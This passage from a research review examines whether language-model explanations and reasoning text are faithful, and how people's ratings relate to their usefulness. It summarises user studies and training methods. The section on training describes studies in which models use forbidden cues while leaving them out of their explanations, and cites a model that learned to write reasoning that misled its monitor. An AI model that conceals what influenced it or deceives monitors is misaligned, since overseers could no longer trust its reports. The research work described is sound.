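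Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare then rated reasoning texts for clarity, ease of following and their own confidence that they had understood them. The texts came from two single models and two combinations of models that wrote a text together, one sentence at a time. Sources whose texts produced more agreement between models received higher ratings. Pal and colleagues advise caution because there were only four sources, and two rankings of four things match perfectly by chance once in 24 times. The sources also differed in other ways. For instance, one of the two low-rated sources was gpt-oss-20b at its lowest reasoning setting, which may have produced terser text.

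Even a firm correlation would not contradict Chen and colleagues, because Pal and colleagues measured whether a text steers its readers to a particular answer, which it can do without describing what led the first model to its answer. They found that agreement on wrong answers rose as well. The high ratings may show that people like reasoning that is easy to follow, and that models can easily follow it too. Many participants lacked the medical expertise to judge the calculations, so Pal and colleagues asked them to rate the texts rather than use them.

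### Actionability as an alternative

In the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (July 2026), Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue that current faithfulness tests do not suit self-explanations. They want researchers to look beyond plausibility and faithfulness to actionability, which is how well an explanation helps people make informed decisions and take effective action.

Herrewijnen and colleagues object to the tests for three reasons. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so a changed answer may be random. Small changes in wording or punctuation can also alter an answer, so a model may treat two questions differently even when they look alike to a person. Finally, models sometimes ignore the input and rely on what they learned in training, or react to an altered input because it is unnatural. They list Mayne and colleagues' work among the existing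 studies of faithfulness, but in a footnote they set aside tests based on predicting a model's behaviour, so they do not examine NSG in detail.

NSG holds up fairly well against these objections. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of randomness by having two models answer the questions repeatedly. An observer who always knew a model's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual figure was about 35% for both, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall. Mayne and colleagues also tried three versions of the instructions with Qwen 3 32B, for example telling it to act as a physician or a cardiologist, and NSG stayed between 26% and 30%. This check was limited because they did not vary details such as punctuation. Using real records largely avoids the problem of unnatural inputs.

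The objection about wording also counts against the explanations. If removing a comma changes a model's answer, an explanation that cites only the patient's symptoms has left out something that affected the answer, and a test should penalise it for that. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept a similar point about models that ignore their input. They call an explanation unfaithful if it attributes the answer to words whose removal doesn't change it.

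They also argue that a model has no access to the process that produces its answers, so its explanations are unlikely to come from introspection. A model's own explanations are better for predicting its behaviour than other models' explanations, which is modest evidence against this. However, the model could have gained that knowledge of itself in training, without introspection.

Actionability is harder to assess because Herrewijnen and colleagues propose ways to measure it but report no experiment. In the hotel review study, a word list from an imperfect surrogate helped people change a classifier's predictions, which supports the general idea that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation. But actionability cannot replace faithfulness. Herrewijnen and colleagues call it a complement and write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon."

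That statement is too strong for some of the uses they propose. They suggest, for example, that a model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to a doctor. The doctor can check each argument against the patient's records, and a sound argument is useful even if it didn't influence the model. Faithfulness matters much more to someone deciding whether to deploy the model. A safety inspector who read GPT-5.2's explanation of the crash dilemma might approve the system as indifferent to gender, and checking the argument would not reveal the mistake. The inspector would have to swap the men and women in the dilemma and ask the model again.

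## Judging a language model's answers with its reasoning shown

Mayne and colleagues' observers used explanations to predict a model's next answer, but most people who read a model's reasoning want to know whether its current answer is right. Several experiments from 2026 tested whether reasoning text helps people judge this. They varied the format of the text or planted mistakes in it, but none measured its faithfulness, so their results are mainly evidence about whether ratings track usefulness.

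### Arguments for an answer and against it

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited 125 high-school graduates to judge answers to problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Most of the graduates could not solve these problems. Each person saw eight answers from the language model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly.

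The study had five groups of 25 participants. One group saw only the answers, a second also saw R1's full reasoning text, and a third saw a short summary of that text. The other two groups saw explanations that a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote afterwards. For one of these groups, the explanations gave reasons for the answer, and for the other, they gave reasons both for and against it.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall | Found it helpful |
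|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | – |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 56.5% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 64.0% |
| Arguments for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning text and one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell the difference. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, though the rise for wrong answers was under 4 points. Full reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. People who saw the full reasoning judged as many answers correctly as people who saw two-sided explanations.

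The paper's main measure, false trust, is the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

False trust was 47.3% among people who saw only the answers and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other groups. The paper's introduction reports that reasoning text and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust, but in these figures it was lower with every format.

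The evidence for two-sided explanations is strongest when they are compared with one-sided ones. In a regression that allowed for differences between people and between problems, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with one-sided explanations as with two-sided ones (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 2.70). The advantage of two-sided explanations over seeing only the answer is less certain. It was significant in the regression, but a simple comparison gives a gain of 7.3 points in correct judgements, with an interval that includes zero (−2.6 to 17.0).

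Two-sided explanations may work because the case against a right answer tends to be weak. In the paper's example, R1 had solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer was mostly a list of mistakes someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half. If objections to wrong answers were more specific, the difference could help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, but Palod and colleagues did not test this.

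The best format also depends on how often the model is wrong. If the model were right 90% of the time, and people still accepted right answers and wrong answers at the same rates as before, they would judge 72% of its answers correctly with full reasoning text, 71% with one-sided explanations and 66% with two-sided ones. Two-sided explanations could still be better where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, as in medicine.

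### What "helpful" meant to these readers

The last column of the table shows how often people agreed that the text helped them understand how the model had reached its answer. One-sided explanations did best, at 83%, although V3 wrote them after seeing only R1's answer, not its reasoning. R1's own reasoning text did worst. This comparison is the closest the experiment comes to testing faithfulness, but it is not a real test, because R1's reasoning text may not have been faithful either and V3 may sometimes have given the same standard method that R1 used. Length probably explains much of the difference, since V3 was limited to 250 words and R1's text could be several times as long.

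Ratings of helpfulness were also a poor guide to whether an answer was right. About 51% of the answers with one-sided explanations rated "helpful" were right, compared with 47% of those with explanations rated "unhelpful" (calculated from the published percentages). For full reasoning text, the figures were 55% and 44%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

People accepted 87% of answers when they called the reasoning text helpful and 36% when they did not. Palod and colleagues take this to mean that finding the text helpful leads people to believe the answer. But participants judged each answer before rating the text, so accepting an answer may also have made them more likely to call the text helpful.

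Earlier experiments that Palod and colleagues review also link explanations to overreliance. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers to general-knowledge questions, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that people rated responses with genuine and unfaithful explanations as equally trustworthy when they saw the two kinds separately.

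### Summaries and full reasoning text

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, ran a larger experiment in which 559 participants each answered ten logical-reasoning questions themselves with a chatbot's help. The questions were in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, one saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer, and one saw the full reasoning and then pressed a button to reveal the answer. The chatbot was right on five of the ten questions, so someone who copied every answer would have scored 5.

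| Measure | Answer only | Summary | Full reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly (out of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimates | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| How interesting and exciting it was to use (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

Summaries significantly raised trust and appeal but did not improve people's scores. This comparison is the more reliable of the two because both groups used the same model, GPT-5. A designer who chose the interface people liked more would have added summaries without improving people's performance.

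Full reasoning text raised trust and appeal about as much as summaries did, but people scored significantly worse with it than with no reasoning, by about half a standard deviation. They still rated the reasoning at least as useful as the summary group did (79 versus 75 out of 100).

The cause of the lower scores is harder to establish. GPT-5 doesn't reveal its full reasoning, so Fernandes and colleagues used a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, for this group. They chose questions on which the two models did equally well, but the smaller model's arguments for its wrong answers may have been more misleading. The button was another difference, although the researchers had expected it to encourage people to think for themselves.

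All three groups overestimated their scores, and the group with full reasoning text did so the most, by about 2.4 questions compared with 1.7 for the answer-only group. Fernandes and colleagues attribute this to fluent text that makes people feel competent. In support, they found that people who enjoyed the interaction more also overestimated more. But participants reported their enjoyment after the task, when those who thought they had done well had more reason to be pleased. Estimates were almost identical with and without full reasoning text, so the gap was larger because people scored lower with the full text and did not notice.

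Reasoning text also did not help people recognise which of their answers were right. On a 100-point scale, people in every group were only 5 to 7 points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Their estimates of their total scores were almost unrelated to their actual scores, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.10.

Full reasoning text seems to have helped people in Palod and colleagues' experiment and hurt them in this one, possibly because the questions differed in difficulty. The exam problems were too hard for most of Palod and colleagues' participants, so they risked little by following the text. The law school questions were more manageable. Participants who saw only the chatbot's answers beat it by more than a point, so relying on its reasoning could make their answers worse. In written comments, 35% of the people with full reasoning text described mostly taking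 the chatbot's answers, compared with 28% of those with summaries. Only about a fifth of the people with full text described working out an answer first and then comparing it with the chatbot's.

### Favourite formats and planted errors

The layout of a model's reasoning can affect how easily a reader finds a mistake, even when the answer is the same. Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 solve 27 problems in arithmetic, logic and fact-finding, each in six formats, and kept only those it solved correctly in all six. Each of the 50 participants saw every format for three problems. For one problem, they looked for errors, which the researchers had planted in some of the texts. For another, they rated how far they would rely on each text and how easy it was to understand. At the end, they chose a favourite format.

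| Format | Favourite of | Found the planted error | Saw an error in a correct text | Would rely on it (1–5) | Easy to understand (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% | 3.32 | 3.66 |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% | 4.04 | 4.12 |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% | 3.37 | 3.61 |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% | 3.88 | 3.62 |
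| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% | 3.52 | 3.28 |
| A general template, then the solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% | 3.54 | 3.08 |

The most popular format was a plan followed by a solution, but people found only 57% of the errors planted in it. They found almost all the errors in plain step-by-step text. Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences do not match how well a format helps them check the reasoning.

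The mismatch is smaller than this suggests. Plans beat plain text by only two votes, 13 to 11. The false alarm rates also rest on very few people, since 20.8% is probably 5 out of 24 and 7.7% is one or two people. The difference in finding planted errors is too large to dismiss in the same way, although the errors differed between formats and some may have been easier to spot.

More specific questions gave better results than the overall vote. When Lim and colleagues asked which format made errors easiest to detect, plain text got the most votes, with 16, and plans got 6. For locating errors, people favoured the series of smaller problems, with plain text second. Those were the two formats in which people had found the most errors. Many of the people who liked plans best therefore did not think plans were best for catching mistakes. They may have valued plans for other reasons, such as showing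 how the parts of a solution depend on one another, for which plans got the most votes. In the alien study, the ratings that followed faithfulness also came from a specific statement.

Lim and colleagues also warn that the popular formats encourage misplaced trust. The study's reliance ratings can't establish this, because every text people rated ended in the right answer, so high ratings were appropriate. Testing for misplaced trust would also require ratings of wrong answers.

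*Graphionale* (2026) compares ordinary written reasoning with reasoning drawn as a graph, and measures misplaced trust in the AI. On verbal problems, graphs significantly reduced overtrust among people who enjoy effortful thinking, yet these people rated the graphs less satisfying and less helpful. This result comes from only half of the participants, and across the whole experiment, graphs also made people who enjoy effortful thinking more likely to distrust the AI when they should have trusted it. On visual problems, graphs made people's trust less accurate.

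### Mistakes that readers can see

Ratings did respond to the quality of the reasoning in a fact-checking experiment. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) had 68 people ask a chatbot six factual questions and decide whether to accept its answers. Three answers came with correct reasoning and three with flawed reasoning. The researchers ended some of the reasoning texts with a sentence that expressed confidence or doubt, such as "I am confident in my reasoning".

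| Reasoning | Trust in the information (1–5) | Accepted the answer | Confidence in the decision (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.09 | 94% | 5.77 |
| Flawed | 3.81 | 86% | 5.47 |
| With a confident sentence | 4.14 | 96% | 5.96 |
| With a doubtful sentence | 3.75 | 84% | 5.31 |

People trusted correct reasoning significantly more than flawed reasoning, but the flaws were easy to see, so this result does not necessarily contradict the other experiments. For example, one question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the chatbot correctly answered that it is not. The flawed reasoning started with the claim that Miami is in California, followed by a statement that the city is on the Atlantic and then the right conclusion. Many people would know that Miami is not in California, and the chatbot's answer placed it in Florida.

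Even so, trust fell by only 0.28 points, and people still accepted 86% of the answers with flawed reasoning. A single sentence expressing confidence or doubt had a larger effect, with trust differing by 0.39 points between the two versions. The researchers added these sentences to both correct and flawed reasoning, so the sentences did not indicate whether the reasoning was correct.

Accepting fewer answers was not necessarily an improvement. In the Miami example, the answer was right despite the flawed reasoning, so anyone who rejected it made a mistake. Sun and colleagues measured whether people responded to bad reasoning but did not measure whether this improved their decisions.

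Several participants complained when the reasoning pointed to one answer and the model gave another. Such a contradiction is one of the few signs of unfaithfulness that a reader can spot without testing the model, because something other than the stated steps must have influenced the answer. Readers have no such sign when the reasoning fits the answer, and Levy and colleagues' participants did little better than chance at identifying which sentences had mattered.

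### Showing readers a quality score

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides most remedies for overreliance into those that encourage people to weigh the evidence themselves, as two-sided explanations do, and those that tell people more about the system and its reliability. In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy of the second kind, which adds computed scores to the explanations of vision-language models (models that answer questions about images). They were concerned with users who cannot check the image, including blind people.

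The first score, visual fidelity, is the share of the details in an explanation that the image confirms. A language model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a clock on the building, and a second model answers them by looking at the image:

visual fidelity = questions answered "yes" / all questions

The second score, contrastiveness, measures how well the explanation rules out other answers. A program hides any mention of the possible answers in the explanation and estimates how strongly the remaining text supports each one:

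contrastiveness = support for the model's answer / total support for all possible answers

In the paper's example, a model was asked what time of day a photograph showed. It answered "noon" when the right answer was "afternoon", and its explanation cited a clock on a building and shadows that suggested the sun was at its highest. Only half of the explanation's details matched the image, so visual fidelity was 0.50. The explanation supported "noon" at 0.98, "afternoon" at 0.72 and the other two options hardly at all, which gives a contrastiveness of 0.57. Multiplying the two scores gives about 0.29, a fairly clear warning that the answer may be wrong. An existing program that scores how well a statement fits common sense gave the same explanation 0.88.

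That program's scores were no better in general. Across three models and three sets of questions, they averaged only 0.01 higher for right answers than for wrong ones, while the product of visual fidelity and contrastiveness averaged 0.16 higher.

He and colleagues then had people judge a model's answers without seeing the images, with 30 participants and 300 judgements in each condition. On questions about everyday photographs, people who saw the product of the two scores were right 11.1 percentage points more often than people who saw only the explanations. They believed wrong answers 15.4 points less often and doubted right answers 5.3 points less often. Each score alone reduced belief in wrong answers by about 2 to 4 points. Random scores did not produce these gains, so the benefit came from the information in the scores rather than from simply seeing a number.

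These figures exclude cases in which people said they were unsure, so some of the improvement could come from people declining to judge the harder questions rather than judging more accurately.

When He and colleagues labelled the same scores simply as the AI's confidence, the results were almost the same, so people did not seem to care what the number measured. Their accuracy depended more on how closely the scores matched the model's actual chance of being right, which explained about 60% of the variation in accuracy between versions. Participants appear to have treated the number as a forecast of whether the answer was correct. They had little other information, whereas Han and colleagues' experts, who ignored the faithfulness scores beside their heat maps, could look at the pictures and rely on their own knowledge.

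Visual fidelity compares an explanation with the image, not with what the model did, so it does not measure faithfulness despite its name. An explanation that mentions a real clock scores well even if the clock had no effect on the model's answer. If the model answered "noon" because it misread the shadows, an explanation that cites those shadows as the model read them is faithful, but its score falls because the image does not confirm them. A low score can still warn users that an answer may be wrong, but it could mislead an engineer trying to find out why.

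## Training models for better-rated or more faithful explanations

In work by He and colleagues, seeing scores helped readers judge finished explanations. Developers can also train a model to earn higher scores or ratings, which changes the explanations it produces. Chen and colleagues warned that training for high ratings may not make explanations a better guide to the model's behaviour.

Preference optimisation trains a language model to produce responses that score well with people or with a reward model, a program that imitates people's judgements. Most of these studies use direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

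### When the judge sees only the text

A reward model usually receives only the prompt and the response, not information about how the response was produced. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) tested whether this leads to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Here, the model would use a forbidden cue to reach the preferred answer and leave the cue out of its explanation.

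In the first of two tasks, a language model solved multiple-choice algebra problems. The prompt included a "math book" that contained the solution to the problem, but told the model not to use the solutions. In the second, the model chose a male or female pronoun for a sentence about, for example, a client and a toolmaker, and the prompt told it not to rely on stereotypes about professions.

To find hidden influence, Ferreira and colleagues reran each prompt without the cue, replacing the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or "toolmaker" with "person". They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the correct or stereotypical answer only when the cue was present and the explanation did not mention the cue. Another language model checked whether explanations mentioned the cue. It agreed with human labels on 95% of a sample of algebra responses but only 79% of pronoun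 responses, so the pronoun figures are less certain.

The main model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Even before the extra training, having the solution in the prompt raised its accuracy by 18.1 percentage points but raised the share of explanations that mentioned using the solution by only 1.6 points. Ferreira and colleagues then generated ten responses to each training prompt, scored them with a reward model, and trained on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. They repeated this with a second reward model.

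They also gave the reward models causal evidence. If removing the cue changed the model's answer, they added a sentence to the response before scoring it, such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." One version added the sentence whenever the answer changed. The other added it only when the model stopped giving the correct or stereotypical answer once the cue was removed. The table shows the share of unfaithful explanations for the model's single most likely response and for the majority result of 16 random attempts.

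| Reward model | Evidence added | Algebra, single response | Algebra, majority of 16 | Pronouns, single response | Pronouns, majority of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 24.8% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 14.1% |
| Smaller | None | 25.7% | 34.0% | 13.2% | 9.8% |
| Smaller | Warning if answer changed | 24.5% | 33.6% | 8.0% | 2.4% |
| Smaller | Warning if cued answer lost | 22.8% | 31.6% | 7.4% | 3.9% |
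| Larger | None | 27.2% | 33.9% | 20.8% | 25.0% |
| Larger | Warning if answer changed | 28.3% | 35.2% | 10.7% | 7.5% |
| Larger | Warning if cued answer lost | 23.6% | 32.5% | 12.3% | 11.7% |

Ordinary training increased the share of unfaithful explanations in six of the eight comparisons. Some increases were tiny, such as the rise from 24.8% to 25.7%, which is about two of the 254 algebra problems. With the smaller reward model, unfaithful explanations of pronoun choices became less common, so the effect depends on the reward model as well as the method.

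The rates also include some answers that changed for other reasons. Before training, 24.8% of the algebra problems met the definition of unfaithfulness, but providing the solution raised accuracy by only 18.1 points. The model must therefore have answered at least 6.7% of the problems correctly only when the solution was missing. Evidently, swapping one piece of text for another can by itself change this model's answers.

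Causal evidence cut the share of unfaithful explanations about pronouns by 39% to 76% compared with ordinary training. In algebra, the largest improvement was 3.6 points, and two of the eight results were slightly worse. The reward models received the warning even when an explanation had already admitted using the cue, so the warning discouraged using the cue as well as concealing it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model relying less on stereotypes rather than describing its reliance more openly. The method also works only if developers know which cue to remove, and Ferreira and colleagues name the need for good altered prompts as a core challenge.

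Ferreira and colleagues used reward models to score correct algebra responses with and without an admission of using the solutions. The larger reward model gave lower scores to responses with the admission only if the prompt had forbidden using the solutions. Otherwise, it scored both kinds highly. A human judge might well do the same, since it is reasonable to mark down a response that admits to breaking a rule, but the judge cannot mark down a response that breaks the rule without saying so.

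Ferreira and colleagues used no human judges, but they cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which training on human feedback led to explanations that deceived evaluators who had little time. They also cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who used a program to monitor a model's reasoning text during training and found that the model learned to write text that misled the monitor.

### A preference for leaving out the cue

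Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used cues such as a Stanford professor's opinion to look for a similar incentive. They collected cases in which a cue had changed a model's answer. For each question, they sampled responses that gave the same answer, some describing the cue's influence and some leaving it out.

In one set-up, GPT-4o stood in for a reward model and rated each response from 0 to 10 for how well it followed the user's instructions. Excluding ties, it rated the response that left out the cue higher 63% of the time for the Gemini model and 71% for the Qwen model. In a separate set-up, Chua and Evans picked the shorter response instead of using a judge. The shorter response left out the cue 69% of the time for Gemini, 73% for DeepSeek-R1 and 82% for Qwen.

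Responses that mention a cue tend to be longer and often wander, as when a model works out one answer and then switches to the one a professor suggested. GPT-4o may therefore have preferred responses that omit the cue because they were tidier. A few of the prompts also told the model not to be swayed, which would justify a lower rating for admitting influence, but the preference persisted for two cues that came with no such instruction. Whatever the reason for the preference, training on these ratings would reward leaving out the cue. The evidence is indirect, because Chua and Evans had no access to the reward models that developers had used.

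"Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?" suggests that reasoning models may mention cues more often because this incentive is weaker for them. Developers train them largely by rewarding correct final answers, which puts less pressure on the text. When a cue giving a professor's opinion changed its answer, DeepSeek-R1 described the influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. A Llama model trained only to imitate R1's responses did so 48% of the time, up from almost never, so models can learn to mention cues by imitation, whatever led R1 to do it.

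### Training for agreement between answer and explanation

Developers can also choose the preferred response by a faithfulness score instead of a rating. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, had small Llama models answer multiple-choice questions and write five explanations of each answer. A feature attribution method scored how much each word of the question contributed to the answer, and how much it contributed to each explanation. The researchers compared the two rankings of words with Spearman's rank correlation:

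agreement = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [m(m² − 1)]

Here m is the number of words and dᵢ is the difference between word i's rank for the answer and its rank for the explanation. If a question has four words and the top two swap places between the rankings, the agreement is 1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × 15) = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

In one example, a model answered "windy" to a question about sailing. An explanation that the wind fills the sails had an agreement score of 0.25, while one that focused on calm seas scored 0.08. Admoni and colleagues used the explanations with the highest and lowest agreement as training pairs. On a set of common-sense questions, training on these pairs raised the larger model's average agreement from 0.18 to 0.21 when the attributions came from LIME, with little change in accuracy. The gains carried over to other sets of questions.

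The improvements mostly did not carry over to other attribution methods. A model that became more self-consistent as measured by LIME did not reliably become so as measured by integrated gradients, or the reverse. Admoni and colleagues describe the two methods' agreement as moderate, but report that they chose the same explanation as the best only about 20% of the time, which is what random choice among five explanations would produce. Each method's choice of the most faithful explanation was therefore close to useless for predicting the other's. The researchers point out that cosine similarity, another measure of agreement, also improved although they had not trained for it. This is weak reassurance, because they calculated it from the same attributions.

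To check that training had not made the explanations worse for readers, three annotators rated 80 explanations for plausibility on a three-point scale. The average was 2.92 before training and 2.88 after. This shows little more than that the explanations did not become obviously worse. Almost every explanation received the top score, so ratings had little room to rise, and a sample this small could have missed a modest fall. The annotators did not rate helpfulness or try to predict the model's answers. Admoni and colleagues call the exercise a sanity check and leave open whether people would find the new explanations more useful.

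### Training reasoning text on one measure and testing it on others

Faithfulness measures disagree about reasoning text too. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three small open models on one measure at a time and tested them on the rest. Four of the training measures were contextual, meaning that they test how the answer changes when the reasoning text is cut short, given a mistake, replaced with filler or reworded. The fifth was parametric, meaning that it makes the model unlearn the knowledge in one reasoning step and checks whether the answer changes.

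Training on the parametric measure improved contextual scores in 47 of 55 comparisons, while training on one contextual measure improved another in only 96 of 144. Training models to be more sensitive to inserted mistakes worsened the rewording score in 8 of 12 comparisons. This makes sense because changing the content of a faithful text should change the answer, but rewording it should not, and a model can become sensitive to both. The improvements were also small. On science questions, even training directly on the parametric measure raised its score by only about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

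Sun and colleagues did not ask people to rate the reasoning. They give much the same reason as Jacovi and Goldberg for not using human judgement to test faithfulness. But asking readers whether the retrained reasoning seemed clearer or more convincing would have shown whether ratings and faithfulness scores rise together.

The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) includes this study and describes its human evaluation of the retrained reasoning, which was a manual reading of examples. Training on contextual measures usually made the reasoning fit the answer better, while training on the parametric measure changed the reasoning less visibly. In one example, a model had to choose a good way to improve health, given the fact that rest is good for you. Before training, it chose a spa trip but wrote that the main benefits of a spa might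 have little to do with health. After training, its reasoning connected the spa with rest. Most readers would prefer the second version, so training for faithfulness can also make explanations more plausible. But the new version could just be a better justification for a choice the model would have made anyway.

The thesis does report people's ratings of two other methods that both use highlighted parts of the input to guide a written explanation. The first, G-TEx, feeds the highlighting into the model during training. Its explanations were more faithful than those of an ordinary trained model, and people rated them slightly higher.

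The second method, CLUE, explains why a fact-checking model is uncertain by pointing to phrases in the evidence that agree or conflict. Its two versions require no further training. One puts the phrases in the prompt, and the other also steers the model's attention towards them. Both were more faithful than explanations from an ordinary prompt, and people generally preferred them. Adding steering made the explanations more faithful still, but people rated them less helpful. Sun suggests that the phrases were too fragmentary and left out context that people considered important. The thesis recommends testing the same explanations for both faithfulness and usefulness, and notes that other researchers have begun to train reasoning text to make a model more predictable, which is the quality that Normalized Simulatability Gain measures.

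### Saliency maps that learn to look sensible

With image classifiers, developers can train the explanation directly. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, studied classifiers that identified items of clothing pasted onto photographs. In the training images, a shortcut also hinted at the right answer: a coloured patch in the corner, the type of background or a tint over the whole picture. One training method added a penalty for saliency maps that strayed from the clothing:

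total loss = classification loss + λ × share of importance outside the clothing

If 30% of the importance falls outside the clothing and λ is 0.5, the penalty is 0.15. A classifier can reduce this penalty by relying more on the clothing, as intended, or by producing a different map while still relying on the shortcut.

This method and a similar one, which matched the map to the outline of the clothing, increased the share of importance the maps placed on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average. But when the shortcut no longer predicted the answer, they improved average accuracy by at most 1.6 points. A simpler method, which also trained the classifier on pictures of the clothing without its surroundings, improved accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points, but improved the maps less.

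Dembinsky and colleagues measured faithfulness by removing the most important pixels first, then the least important first, and comparing how soon the classifier's prediction changed. None of the methods reliably improved this score. One test combined all the training methods on images in which the coloured patch indicated the correct class 95% of the time. The classifier came to rely more on the clothing, and its maps shifted towards the clothing, but the maps became less faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues attribute this to the maps changing more than the classifier's behaviour did. The original maps had accurately shown that the classifier relied on the patch. In the toy review, this would be like slightly reducing the weight of "Friday" while moving all the highlighting to "great".

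Dembinsky and colleagues used overlap with the clothing as a stand-in for plausibility instead of having people rate these maps. This is reasonable for pictures with one obvious object. Their images were artificial, and they note that training on explanations can work well when the target comes from real knowledge of causes, such as the stress field around a crack in metal.

### Reasoning that teaches models but tires readers

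Reasoning text is also used to train other models, and people may not like reading the text that works well for this. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models to answer questions about events that overlap in time. They compared four kinds of reasoning text: DeepSeek-R1's original text, summaries of it, explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote from it, and short correct reasoning generated by a program. They had 100 people, 25 for each kind, rate five examples on five-point scales. The table shows some of the results.

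| Reasoning text | Understood the reasoning | No major gaps | Consistent with the facts given | Mentally demanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1's original text | 3.46 | 3.33 | 3.34 | 4.65 |
| Summary | 4.55 | 4.54 | 4.24 | 2.87 |
| Explanation | 4.27 | 4.26 | 4.29 | 2.92 |
| Program-generated | 4.56 | 4.72 | 4.84 | 2.31 |

Training on R1's original text produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, but people rated that text lowest on every quality. The program's reasoning received the highest ratings and was among the least effective training data. Choosing the reasoning people preferred as training data would have produced a less accurate model.

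Bhambri and colleagues group the questions about gaps and facts under "faithfulness", but neither is about what led R1 to its answer. If anything, readers gave lower ratings to the only one of the four texts that R1 had written on its way to the answer. The other three came from a different model or a program. Similarly, Palod and colleagues found that readers rated R1's own reasoning as less helpful than arguments that another model wrote afterwards.

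Length could explain both parts of the result. R1's text is often long and repetitive, which tires readers but may give a small model more worked steps to learn from. Bhambri and colleagues did not compare long and short versions of the same content, and they used only one set of questions.
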